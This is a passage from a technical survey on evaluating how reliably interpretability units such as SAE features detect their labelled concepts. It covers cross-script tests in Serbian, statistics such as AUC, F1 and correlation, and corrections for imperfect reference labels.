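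Both studies may be right about their own SAEs. The widest dictionary in the GPT-2 experiment was smaller than any of the Gemma Scope SAEs that Tian and colleagues tested. When Huang and colleagues held $k$ at 64 on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, and raised the width from 16,384 to 65,536, sensitivity did fall slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647. They also averaged the model's activations over each text before applying the SAE, although they had trained it on individual tokens, and a feature that fires strongly on one word can disappear in the average. The disagreement about how many features should be active is harder to explain, because Tian and colleagues saw the opposite trend across several types of SAE, including TopK.

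The choice of texts mattered nearly as much as the choice of $k$. In the same SAEs, with a width of 12,288 and $k$ at 128, the rare features had a sensitivity of 0.585 on one set of 148 pairs of texts and 0.467 on another set of 1,712 pairs. A sensitivity figure for an SAE therefore means little unless we know which texts were used to measure it.

### The same meaning in another script

A paraphrase changes the words but usually keeps the language and the alphabet. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, varied all three in a controlled way. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other without loss. If a feature fires on a sentence in one alphabet but not in the other, the difference can't come from the meaning, the words or their order.

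Karne took 300 sentences about news, travel and general knowledge from a collection of professional translations, in English, Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers then checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and read naturally. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the others, usually by changing one to three words.

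Karne used SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on Gemma-3-27B. For each sentence, Karne selected the features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The two texts differ in language and alphabet, so a feature that fires on both is probably responding to the meaning. Karne then kept only the features whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions", rather than a language or a type of character. At layer 53, this left 1,392 feature-sentence pairs. The table gives the share of pairs in which the feature did not fire on another version of the sentence.

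| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian in Cyrillic nearly five times as often as reworded English, and 1.35 times as often as the same Serbian in Latin letters (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). At layer 16, the miss rates for the two alphabets were nearly equal. Smaller models in the same family showed the same pattern, with ratios of 1.33 and 1.18 in their deepest tested layers.

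A feature was included only if it fired on certain texts, and the English paraphrase and the Russian original are both rewordings of those texts. Neither Serbian version had that advantage, so the gap between English and Serbian is probably larger than it would be for features chosen without regard to language. Karne therefore treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is fair because neither Serbian version was used to select features.

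Karne suggests that the pattern follows the training data. English accounts for 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public archive, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Serbian websites use Latin letters more than Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, though three languages are too few to rule out others. Whatever the cause, an auditor who relies on a feature labelled "deception" cannot tell from the label that it may work less well in Serbian.

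### Reading only the final token

Karne used only a feature's activation on the last token of each sentence. By then the model has processed the whole sentence, and each version has one chance to activate the feature. Counting activations on any token would have given Serbian Cyrillic more chances than English, because the Cyrillic originals average 45 tokens and the English ones 26.

Karne also tried combining all the tokens of a sentence. Taking the maximum made the sets of active features overlap almost completely, and the average gave results that varied erratically from layer to layer. Only the last token clearly separated versions of the same sentence from unrelated sentences. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), another study that uses Serbian in this way, also found the last token more robust than the average.

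The drawback is that a feature can fire earlier in the sentence but not at the end. The last token is often a full stop, and a feature for Olympic athletes might fire on an athlete's name but not on the full stop ten words later. Karne would count that as a miss, though it would not be a miss under Anthropic's rule, which accepts a firing anywhere in the passage. Differences in word order between languages add to the problem, since the same name may come near the end of one version and near the start of another. Word order doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian versions.

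A second complication is that the labelled concept is often absent from the missed sentences. Karne examined 60 of the misses by hand and judged that the concept was at least partly present in only 58% of them. For example, one feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Cyrillic one. Something other than emergency preparedness apparently activated the feature, so its failure to fire on the Cyrillic version was not a missed instance of the labelled concept. The miss rates therefore measure how often a feature stops firing when a sentence is translated, not how sensitive it is to its labelled concept. Karne didn't check the sentences on which the features fired in every version, so the share of those that contain the labelled concept is unknown.

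### Changing the concept and keeping the rest

A rewrite can also remove the concept while leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues replaced the key adjective in such sentences with its opposite, so that a "negligible" impact on the economy became a "drastic" one. The neuron responded about as strongly to the large changes as to the small ones. It had seemed to detect smallness only because the top examples happened to contain small changes. Among 100 explanations with false alarms, they found at least six in which the neuron also fired on the opposite of its supposed concept.

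Misses and false alarms can suggest the same correction to an explanation. For another neuron, explained as "days of the week", the misses included days that did not follow the word "on", and the false alarms included "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". Pairs such as "on Wednesday" and "every Wednesday" differ only in the word before the weekday, so they would show what must accompany the weekday for the neuron to fire. A list of weekdays in varied sentences would show only that the neuron is unreliable.

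### How much variation a test allows

The tests differ mainly in what the new text has to share with the material it came from.

| Test | Starting point | What the new text keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2023) | An explanation of the neuron | A word or phrase that fits the explanation |
| Tian and colleagues | 15 excerpts on which the feature fired | Everything the excerpts have in common |
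| Huang and colleagues (2026) | A text on which the feature fired | The meaning |
| Karne | A sentence on which the feature fired in English and Russian | The meaning, but not always the language or alphabet |

If a writer follows Tian and colleagues' instructions for the unit that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", they will keep the phrases and change the surrounding text, and the unit's sensitivity will be close to 100%. If they paraphrase the same excerpts instead, "don't stop" may become "keep going", and the sensitivity may drop to almost nothing. The high sensitivity is correct if the unit is labelled as a detector of the two phrases, and the low one is correct if it is labelled "encouragement to continue".

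High sensitivity to texts modelled on a unit's own examples is therefore evidence only that the unit reliably detects whatever those examples share. A low score is more damaging, because the unit has failed on texts that people can hardly tell from its own examples. Rewrites test whether the unit responds to something more general than wording. A unit that fails this test may have a narrower meaning than the researcher assumed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some features may represent details of vocabulary or grammar, which a paraphrase is bound to change.

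Tests that start from texts on which the unit fired can't produce a kind of instance that never activates it, unless the writer happens to include one. The brain sciences feature, for example, missed the passage about nerve fibres and scar tissue. If its excerpts are mostly about neuroscience books and courses, a writer asked for similar texts will produce more about books and courses, and a translator will translate the same excerpts into Russian. The feature could do well on both tests and still miss most passages about nerve fibres. A writer given only the words "brain sciences" might include such a passage, and so might a researcher who chose passages by subject and then had them reworded.

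## Comparing activations with and without the concept

The detector's labels split a unit's activations into two lists, one from inputs that contain the concept and one from inputs that don't. Most papers reduce these lists to a single statistic. The choice of statistic can change which of two units ranks higher, and some popular ones barely change when a unit fails to fire on half of the inputs that contain its concept.

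### Reading a coloured histogram

A histogram of activations has one bar for each range of values, and the bar's height shows the number of tokens in that range. Bricken and colleagues drew one for their Arabic feature and coloured each bar by the proxy scores of its tokens. The table below gives the same kind of information, using made-up counts that match the earlier table of 1,300 Arabic tokens and the published precision of 25% for the weakest firings and 98% for the strongest.

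| Activation | Arabic tokens | Other tokens | Share that is Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 998,510 | 0.05% |
| Above 0, up to 1 | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| Above 1, up to 5 | 280 | 60 | 82% |
| Above 5 | 490 | 10 | 98% |

Each row corresponds to one bar of the histogram, and the mix of colours in the bar shows the precision at that level of activation. The Arabic column shows the sensitivity, because the 490 of its 1,300 tokens that are at zero are misses. Sensitivity is harder to see than precision in the histogram, because the bar at zero would be about 2,000 times as tall as the next tallest and the misses would fill 0.05% of it. A chart of nonzero activations leaves the misses out. So does a chart that weights each token by its activation, which Bricken and colleagues also drew, because a miss has a weight of zero.

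Misses are easier to see in separate histograms for Arabic tokens and other tokens, each in percentages of its own total. The histograms would show zero activation on 38% of Arabic tokens and 99.98% of other tokens.

The table also shows the effect of the firing threshold. For a unit with activation $a$, the sensitivity at threshold $t$ is

$$S(t) = P(a > t \mid \text{concept})$$

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers the Arabic unit's sensitivity from 62% to 59% and raises its precision from 81% to 92%. At a threshold of 5, sensitivity is 38% and precision is 98%. Because sensitivity depends on the threshold, a sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without it.

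Zero is a natural threshold for SAE features, but many neurons have no obvious equivalent. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a neuron as active on the inputs that activate it most, using a fixed share such as the top 5%. For each metric, they used the share that worked best on a small validation set of neurons. They found that no single share suited every neuron well, and that metrics using the full range of activations did somewhat better than those that needed a threshold.

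### From tokens to passages

If the detector labels whole passages, the researcher has to combine the activations of many tokens into one. Turner and colleagues took the highest activation in each 128-token passage. At a threshold of zero, the highest and the average activation of an SAE feature always give the same result, since both are above zero whenever the feature fires at least once. At higher thresholds they can differ, because a passage where the feature fires once, at 6.4, has a maximum of 6.4 but an average of 0.05. The maximum is never below the average, so at any threshold its sensitivity is at least as high.

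Taking the maximum also picks up more chance firings, so it needs a stricter threshold. If a higher threshold cuts a unit's chance firings from 1 in 100 tokens to 1 in 10,000, the share of 128-token passages with a chance firing drops from 72% to 1.3%.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared ways of combining tokens. Most of their units were concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations fitted to labelled examples. A token's activation is the dot product of its internal representation with the concept vector. For each method and concept, they chose the layer and threshold that worked best on validation data, then measured F1 on test data. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which reads both images and text.

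| Dataset | Highest token | Average of tokens | Last token | Random token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GoEmotions (emotional text) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The highest token gave the best results on every dataset. The last token did about as well as a random one, although Karne found the last token most useful for comparing versions of a sentence. The tasks differ, since a dog may occupy one corner of a photograph, while the meaning of a sentence builds up towards its end.

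### Reliable signals in the strongest activations

Goldberg and colleagues also compared the two distributions token by token. On OpenSurfaces, a dataset of photographs with labelled surfaces, they set a threshold at the 98th percentile of activations on tokens from images without the concept. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens inside the concept's labelled region exceeded it, but most images that contained the concept had at least one token that did.

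They then varied the threshold while still judging each input by its highest token activation. For most concepts, F1 for whole images or texts peaked when only 5% to 10% of the concept's tokens exceeded the threshold. Lowering the threshold captured more of the concept's tokens but also let in tokens from inputs without the concept.

Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern by attention, which lets each token take in information from others. If part of the model measures how strongly each token expresses a concept and adds more of that concept, tokens that already express it strongly give more weight to one another and so receive a larger boost. The gap between them and the other tokens then grows from layer to layer. With enough layers, the strongest tokens would reach similar strengths, but they argue that real models have too few layers for that to happen.

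SAE features detected concepts competitively but were an exception, because their F1 was similar whichever share of the strongest activations the detector used. Goldberg and colleagues suggest this is because SAE training already encourages features to be inactive on most tokens. Their results therefore give less reason to raise the threshold for an SAE feature than for a concept vector.

### Two units and nine statistics

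Suppose 1,300 of 1,000,000 tokens are instances of a concept. Unit A fires on 650 of the instances and on nothing else. Unit B fires on all 1,300 and on 5,000 other tokens. For simplicity, every firing has an activation of 1.

| Statistic | What it measures | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of instances on which the unit fires | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Precision | Share of firings that are on instances | 1.00 | 0.21 |
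| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Firings on instances, divided by all tokens that are firings or instances | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely the activation tracks the label | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | Average precision as a falling threshold raises sensitivity from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
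| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | Chance that a random instance has a higher activation than a random other token | 0.75 | 0.997 |
| Mean activation difference | Average activation on instances minus the average on other tokens | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | Separation of the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) | 0.56 | 0.99 |

The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of other tokens on which the unit fires, as the threshold changes. The area under it is closely related to the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two groups by ranking their values. $U$ comes from pairing every instance with every other token. A pair adds 1 if the instance has the higher activation and ½ if the two are equal. With $n_1$ instances and $n_0$ other tokens,

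$$\text{AUC} = \frac{U}{n_1 n_0}$$

Unit A fires on 650 instances, which rank above every other token, so each of their pairs adds 1. The 650 misses have an activation of zero, the same as every other token, so each of their pairs adds ½. The AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Because misses still add ½ per pair, a unit that missed 80% of instances and fired on nothing else would have an AUC of 0.60. Unit B's instances tie only with the 5,000 other tokens on which it fires. These are 0.5% of all other tokens, so the AUC is only 0.0025 below 1.

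AUC, the mean activation difference and the Jensen–Shannon distance are higher for B, while F1, IoU, correlation and AUPRC are higher for A. The first three measures depend only on the shape of each distribution, so B's 5,000 false alarms count as 0.5% of the other tokens. The other four also depend on the number of tokens in each group, and 5,000 false alarms greatly outnumber 1,300 instances.

This makes F1 risky on a test set a researcher has put together. Suppose the set contained the 1,300 instances and only 1,300 other tokens. B would fire on about seven of the others, and its F1 would rise from 0.34 to above 0.99. A's F1 would remain 0.67, so the ranking would reverse even though neither unit had changed. Each unit's AUC would stay about the same.

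Which unit is better depends on the use. Unit B would suit a monitor that passes suspicious text to a person for review, because it misses no instances of the concept. A firing of unit A is far better evidence that the concept is present than a firing of unit B.

IoU adds no information to F1, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. The two always rank units in the same order. The mean activation difference doubles if every activation doubles, so it can't be compared between units with different activation scales. It also can't distinguish a unit that fires at 10 on a tenth of instances from one that fires at 1 on all of them.

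McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that AUPRC is not generally better than AUC for rare concepts, although researchers often recommend it. They show that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. If a concept is common in English text and rare in Serbian, choosing units by AUPRC could therefore favour a unit that misses fewer instances in English but just as many in Serbian.

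### Why one correlation can't reveal sensitivity

Pearson correlation has a simple form when both the concept and the unit's firing are yes-or-no variables. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) gives the formula in counts. In shares of all tokens, with sensitivity $S$, base rate $b$ and firing rate $f$, it is

$$r = \frac{Sb - bf}{\sqrt{b(1-b)\,f(1-f)}}$$

$Sb$ is the share of tokens on which the concept is present and the unit fires. With precision $P$, the same share is $Pf$, so it also equals $\sqrt{Sb \times Pf}$. Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by $\sqrt{bf}$ gives

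$$r = \frac{\sqrt{SP} - \sqrt{bf}}{\sqrt{(1-b)(1-f)}}$$

If the concept and the firings are both rare, $b$ and $f$ are close to zero, and the correlation is close to $\sqrt{SP}$. For unit B, the exact correlation is 0.453 and $\sqrt{SP}$ is 0.454. *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall* (2023) derives the same limit for object detection in images, where a detector correctly ignores an almost unlimited number of possible boxes.

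A correlation of 0.71 therefore means that sensitivity times precision is about 0.5. The unit could fire on half of the instances with perfect precision, like unit A, or on all of them with 50% precision. In general, sensitivity can be anywhere between $r^2$ and 1. If the Arabic feature's firings were all equally strong, its correlation of 0.74 would fit any sensitivity from 55% to 100%.

Real activations vary in strength, which makes correlation even harder to interpret. Take a unit that fires on every instance of a rare concept and on nothing else, with firings that have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its correlation with the label is about

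$$r \approx \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

If the standard deviation equals the mean, the correlation is again 0.71, although the unit makes no errors at all.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues used two sanity checks to compare 18 metrics. Each check starts with a unit and the labels that fit it, then corrupts the labels at random.

The *extra labels test* doubles the number of inputs labeled as instances by adding the label to random other inputs. This simulates a name that is too general, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to pets. A unit that matched the original labels perfectly now has a precision of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, the same as unit A.

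The *missing labels test* erases each label with probability one half. This imitates a name that is too specific, such as "dog" for the pet neuron. The perfect unit then has sensitivity 1 and precision 0.5.

A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues required a drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested units from image and language models, as well as simulated units that fired on exactly the labelled inputs. A metric passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of units in every version of both tests. The table shows how often the scores dropped for units from real models.

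| Metric | Name in Oikarinen and colleagues | Extra labels (unit misses instances) | Missing labels (unit has false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Precision | 99.8% | 45.7% |
| Precision | Recall | 0% | 98.7% |
| F1 | F1-score | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| IoU | IoU | 99.8% | 93.6% |
| Correlation | Correlation | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | Correlation (T&R) | 60.3% | 87.8% |
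| AUC | Inverse AUC | 100.0% | 52.8% |
| AUPRC | Inverse AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Mean activation difference | MAD | 99.3% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 70.4% | 23.8% |

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as the prediction, so their "AUC" and "AUPRC" measure how well the labels predict when the unit fires. The "inverse" versions measure how well the activations predict the labels.

F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and their version of AUPRC passed. The inverse version passed for the rarer simulated concepts but failed for those present in half of all inputs. Doubling the labels of such a concept marks nearly every input as an instance, so precision is close to 1 at any threshold.

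The extra labels test matters more for finding misses, and sensitivity, AUC and the mean activation difference all do well on it. They fail the other test, so they can give a high score to a unit with many false alarms, as AUC does for unit B. Precision fails the extra labels test completely because it doesn't use inputs that don't activate the unit.

### Rarity and samples with too few misses

Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. When a simulated unit fired on 10% of inputs, erasing half of its labels lowered the AUC by 0.026. At 1% the drop was 0.0025, and at 0.1% it was 0.0003, too small to count. In every case half of the unit's firings had become false alarms, but the rarer the concept, the smaller their share of the inputs without it. Accuracy has the same problem, since a unit that never fires gives the correct output on nearly every input when the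 concept is rare.

Correlation passes both tests on a random sample of inputs but fails the extra labels test with top-and-random sampling, for which Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. As with the five random texts in OpenAI's score, any misses must be among the random inputs, and there may be none. The table compares how often the score dropped for simulated units with the chance that 25 random inputs include at least one extra label.

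| Share of inputs with the original concept | Score dropped | Chance of an extra label among 25 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | about 93% |
| 1% | 22.6% | about 22% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | about 2.5% |

The close match suggests that the metric usually fails because the sample contains no misses for it to measure. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores among explanations that OpenAI had scored highly. Weighting the inputs to correct for how they were sampled would solve the problem, but only if the sample included enough random inputs to contain some misses.

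Texts written for the test have a related weakness. The researcher knows that they contain the concept, but usually compares them with a collection of ordinary texts, some of which also contain it, so the labels are incomplete. A few unlabelled instances have little effect on AUC and the mean activation difference, which makes these measures convenient for such tests. For the same reason, they are insensitive to false alarms. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend that researchers who use written texts also measure precision separately on ordinary inputs, as Huang and colleagues did.

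Because random labels only crudely imitate a wrong name, Oikarinen and colleagues also tried replacing an image label with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. F1, IoU and correlation still dropped for more than 99% of the neurons.

They also tested whether each metric could pick out the right explanation for units with known concepts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, F1 and IoU at 0.81, sensitivity at 0.80, AUC at 0.76, and correlation with top-and-random sampling at 0.66. Most of these units were in a model's final layer, so the ranking may be different for hidden units. In a separate check, adding the same constant to every activation reduced cosine similarity's score almost to zero but didn't change correlation's, because correlation subtracts the mean first.

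A metric that passes both tests can still be a poor measure of misses, because it may not distinguish them from false alarms. The perfect simulated unit's F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 if the unit starts to miss half of the instances, and it falls by the same amount if half of the unit's firings become false alarms. IoU and correlation are just as ambiguous. A paper that reports any of these three metrics should also report sensitivity and precision.

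### How well SAE features separate concepts

A unit may fire for several concepts but at different strengths for each. A count of its firings would make it look indiscriminate, even if its activation were enough to tell the concepts apart. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure this with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For $k$ concepts with activation distributions $f_1, \dots, f_k$, it is

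$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}, \qquad M = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} f_i$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and $M$ is the average of the distributions. If the distributions are identical, the average is no more spread out than each of them, so $D$ is 0. If they don't overlap at all, $D$ is 1.

The same formula gives the distances for units A and B, with the instances and the other tokens as the two groups. Unit A fires on 50% of instances and 0% of other tokens, so the average distribution has 25% firings and an entropy of 0.81 bits. The two groups have entropies of 1 and 0 bits, which average 0.5. The difference between 0.81 and 0.5 is 0.31, and unit A's distance is the square root of that, 0.56.

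Fereidouni and colleagues calculated the score for each unit and averaged the scores over a layer. The table compares the neurons of Gemma-2-2B with the features of two SAEs trained on the model.

| Dataset | Neurons | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
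| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |

The SAE features separate the concepts better on every dataset, and the wider SAE does better than the narrower one. Fereidouni and colleagues found the same trend with a simpler measure. They identified the 80 units with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of their top neurons, compared with about 18% of their top features in the narrower SAE.

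These scores are weak evidence of sensitivity. Fereidouni and colleagues set $D$ to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept, however few there are. A feature that fired on one sports article and missed thousands would get a perfect score. SAE features fire rarely, so this rule may raise their average score, especially in the wider SAE. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity directly and found it was lower in wider SAEs. Both results can be true, since features in a wider dictionary may be more specific but miss more instances of their concepts.

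The distance is also the same whichever group has the higher activations. A unit that fired on every token except the instances of a concept would have a distance of 1 and a sensitivity of zero for that concept.

### Significant results with many misses

The Mann–Whitney test turns $U$ into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups had the same distribution. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that the unit's activations are related to the concept. It doesn't measure how strong the relationship is or how many instances the unit misses.

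Dalal and colleagues used the test on their scene-classifying network. For the "crosswalk" neuron, they compared 47 new crosswalk images with images found for the other names. The neuron activated on 43 of the crosswalk images and on 29% of the others, with a p-value below 0.00001. Its sensitivity was high, but a much less sensitive neuron could have had a p-value just as low. Suppose a neuron activated on only 10 of the 47 crosswalk images, missing 37, and on none of 900 others. If its activations were unrelated to the label, the probability that all ten images would be crosswalks would be less than one in a trillion.

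The test also rejected few names. Dalal and colleagues applied it to 55 pairs of neurons and names from three naming methods, and 52 were significant at the 5% level. All 55 had already met the requirement that the neuron activate on at least 80% of its target images, so the significance test ruled out only three more.

Large samples make even weak relationships significant. For two yes-or-no variables and $n$ inputs, *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives the link between the correlation $r$ and the chi-square statistic, which measures the evidence against independence:

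$$\chi^2 = n r^2$$

Suppose a unit fires on 20% of the 1,300 instances and on 10% of the other 998,700 tokens. It misses 80% of the instances, and only about one in 400 of its firings is on an instance. The correlation between the unit's firing and the concept's presence is 0.012. Yet with a million tokens, the chi-square statistic is about 144, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A confidence interval for the sensitivity would make the weakness obvious, because it would lie close to 20%.

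A stricter test can rule out a particular false explanation, but it has the same limitation. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, looked for features of video models that respond to motion. A feature that seems to track leftward movement may respond only to the positions that a moving object passes through. To separate motion from position, they made 3,000 videos of a white ball on a grey background, choosing starting positions, some off-screen, so that the ball was equally likely to be anywhere on the screen in every frame.

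A feature that depends only on the ball's position then has the same expected activation in every frame, so its average covariance with speed or any other property of the motion must be zero apart from chance. A significant covariance therefore shows that the feature depends on more than the current position. Li and colleagues point out that the test can miss real motion features, for example if their activation has a nonlinear relationship with speed. A significant result also doesn't identify which property of the motion the feature responds to. Even if a feature does respond to speed, the test doesn't measure how often the feature fails to activate when the ball is moving fast.

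## How far the estimate can be trusted: detector errors, rare concepts and small samples

The statistics for comparing activations with and without a concept all assume that the detector's labels are correct, but a detector can be independent of the unit and still be wrong. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* makes this distinction for disease at the root of a tooth. A dentist who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray judges independently, but the scan detects only about 90% of the disease that tissue samples confirm.

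### Inputs that the detector flags by mistake

Let $p$ be the detector's precision, the share of its flagged inputs that really contain the concept. If the unit fires on a share $F_{\text{true}}$ of the correctly flagged inputs and a share $F_{\text{false}}$ of the wrongly flagged ones, then

$$\text{measured sensitivity} = p\,F_{\text{true}} + (1-p)\,F_{\text{false}}$$

If a detector flags 1,000 passages but only 600 contain the concept, a unit that fires on 95% of the 600 and none of the other 400 has a measured sensitivity of 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 0% = 57%. It appears to miss 43% of instances when it misses only 5% of the real ones. The base64 feature's proxy lowered its measured sensitivity in this way by flagging hexadecimal strings. The reduction is smaller when the unit shares some of the detector's mistakes. If the unit also fired on half of the 400, its measured sensitivity would be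 77%.

Dividing 57% by 0.6 recovers the 95%, provided that the unit never fires on wrongly flagged inputs and the researcher knows $p$. If a hand check of 50 flagged passages found 30 real instances, $p$ could plausibly lie anywhere between 46% and 72%, and the corrected sensitivity could be anything from 79% upwards. Counting the unit's firings on the 30 confirmed instances is better, because that estimate doesn't involve $p$.

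Precision falls quickly as a concept becomes rarer. A judge that recognises 90% of instances and wrongly flags 1% of other inputs has a precision of 99% on a test set in which half of the inputs are instances, but only 10.5% when the base rate is 0.13%. At that base rate, even a unit that fired on every instance and on none of the wrongly flagged inputs would have a measured sensitivity of 10.5%. Sensitivity normally doesn't depend on the base rate, but Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows with simulations that it does when the reference labels contain errors.

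### Instances that the detector never finds

A detector that finds only typical instances makes a unit look more sensitive than it is. Suppose a keyword search finds 60% of the instances of a concept and flags nothing else. The unit fires on 95% of those instances but on only 20% of the ones the search misses. Its true sensitivity is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%, but the test estimates it at 95%. Hand-checking the flagged passages wouldn't reveal the problem, because they are all real instances.

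The size of this error depends on how often the detector and the unit fail on the same inputs. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which blood culture, the usual reference test for typhoid, gives no false alarms but finds only half of the cases. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% is compared against it. The new test's measured sensitivity is the correct 80% if the two tests fail independently, 100% if the new test detects every case that culture detects, and 60% if the cases they detect overlap as little as possible. Storey and colleagues think independence is unlikely when tests detect related biological signs.

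For units and detectors, overlap is the more likely problem, since both tend to do well on obvious instances. The effects of false flags and overlooked instances on the estimate can also cancel out. If the keyword search had a precision of 68% and the unit never fired on the search's false flags, the measured sensitivity would happen to equal the correct value of 65%.

### Corrections borrowed from medicine

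Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared formulas that correct a test's sensitivity for errors in the reference. The one that performed best, from Staquet and colleagues, can be written for a unit as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{a - f g}{e - f N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs, $e$ the number that the detector flags, $g$ the number on which the unit fires and $a$ the number on which both happen. The detector's false alarm rate, $f$, is the share of concept-free inputs that it flags. The formula roughly removes the flags that the detector would produce by mistake. The detector's sensitivity cancels out, so the researcher needs to know only $f$.

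One of the paper's clinical examples compares a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy in 261 patients. Each test was positive in 62 patients, and both were positive in 40, so the uncorrected sensitivity of the cell test is 40/62, or 65%. Given the biopsy's false alarm rate of 9%, the Staquet formula raises this to (40 − 5.6)/(62 − 23.5), or 89%, while Brenner's formula lowers it to 50%. In simulations where the two tests made independent errors, the Staquet formula came close to the true sensitivity and Brenner's underestimated it. Neither formula worked when the errors were substantially correlated.

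The Staquet formula is also unreliable for rare conditions. In one simulation with a prevalence of 1%, the average corrected sensitivity was above five trillion. When nearly all inputs lack the concept, $fN$ can be almost as large as $e$, and a small error in $f$ can bring the denominator close to zero. Suppose a detector finds 1,170 of the 1,300 Arabic tokens in a sample of a million tokens and wrongly flags 499 others. With the correct $f$ of 0.05%, the formula returns the Arabic unit's true sensitivity of 62%. With an incorrect $f$ of 0.15%, it returns about 430%.

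Another route is to correct the base rate, then multiply precision by the firing rate and divide by the corrected base rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the share of inputs that a language model judge accepts:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{share accepted} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

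Both accuracy figures on the right describe the judge, and specificity is the share of true negatives that it correctly rejects. When a concept is rare, even a low false-positive rate can also make most of the judge's acceptances wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge wrongly accepted 3 of 94 known negatives, or 3.2%. If that judge looked for a concept present in 0.13% of inputs, with the same error rate, it would accept about 3.3% of inputs, and nearly all of those acceptances would be mistakes.

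A correction measured on one kind of text may not suit another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions from two other models. The denominator of the formula above was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. At 0.09, the correction turns an error of one percentage point in the share accepted into an error of about 11 points. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using a single calibration for both models made the better model look confidently worse. A researcher who has measured a judge's errors on encyclopedia articles should therefore measure them again before using the judge on forum posts.

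### Using two detectors

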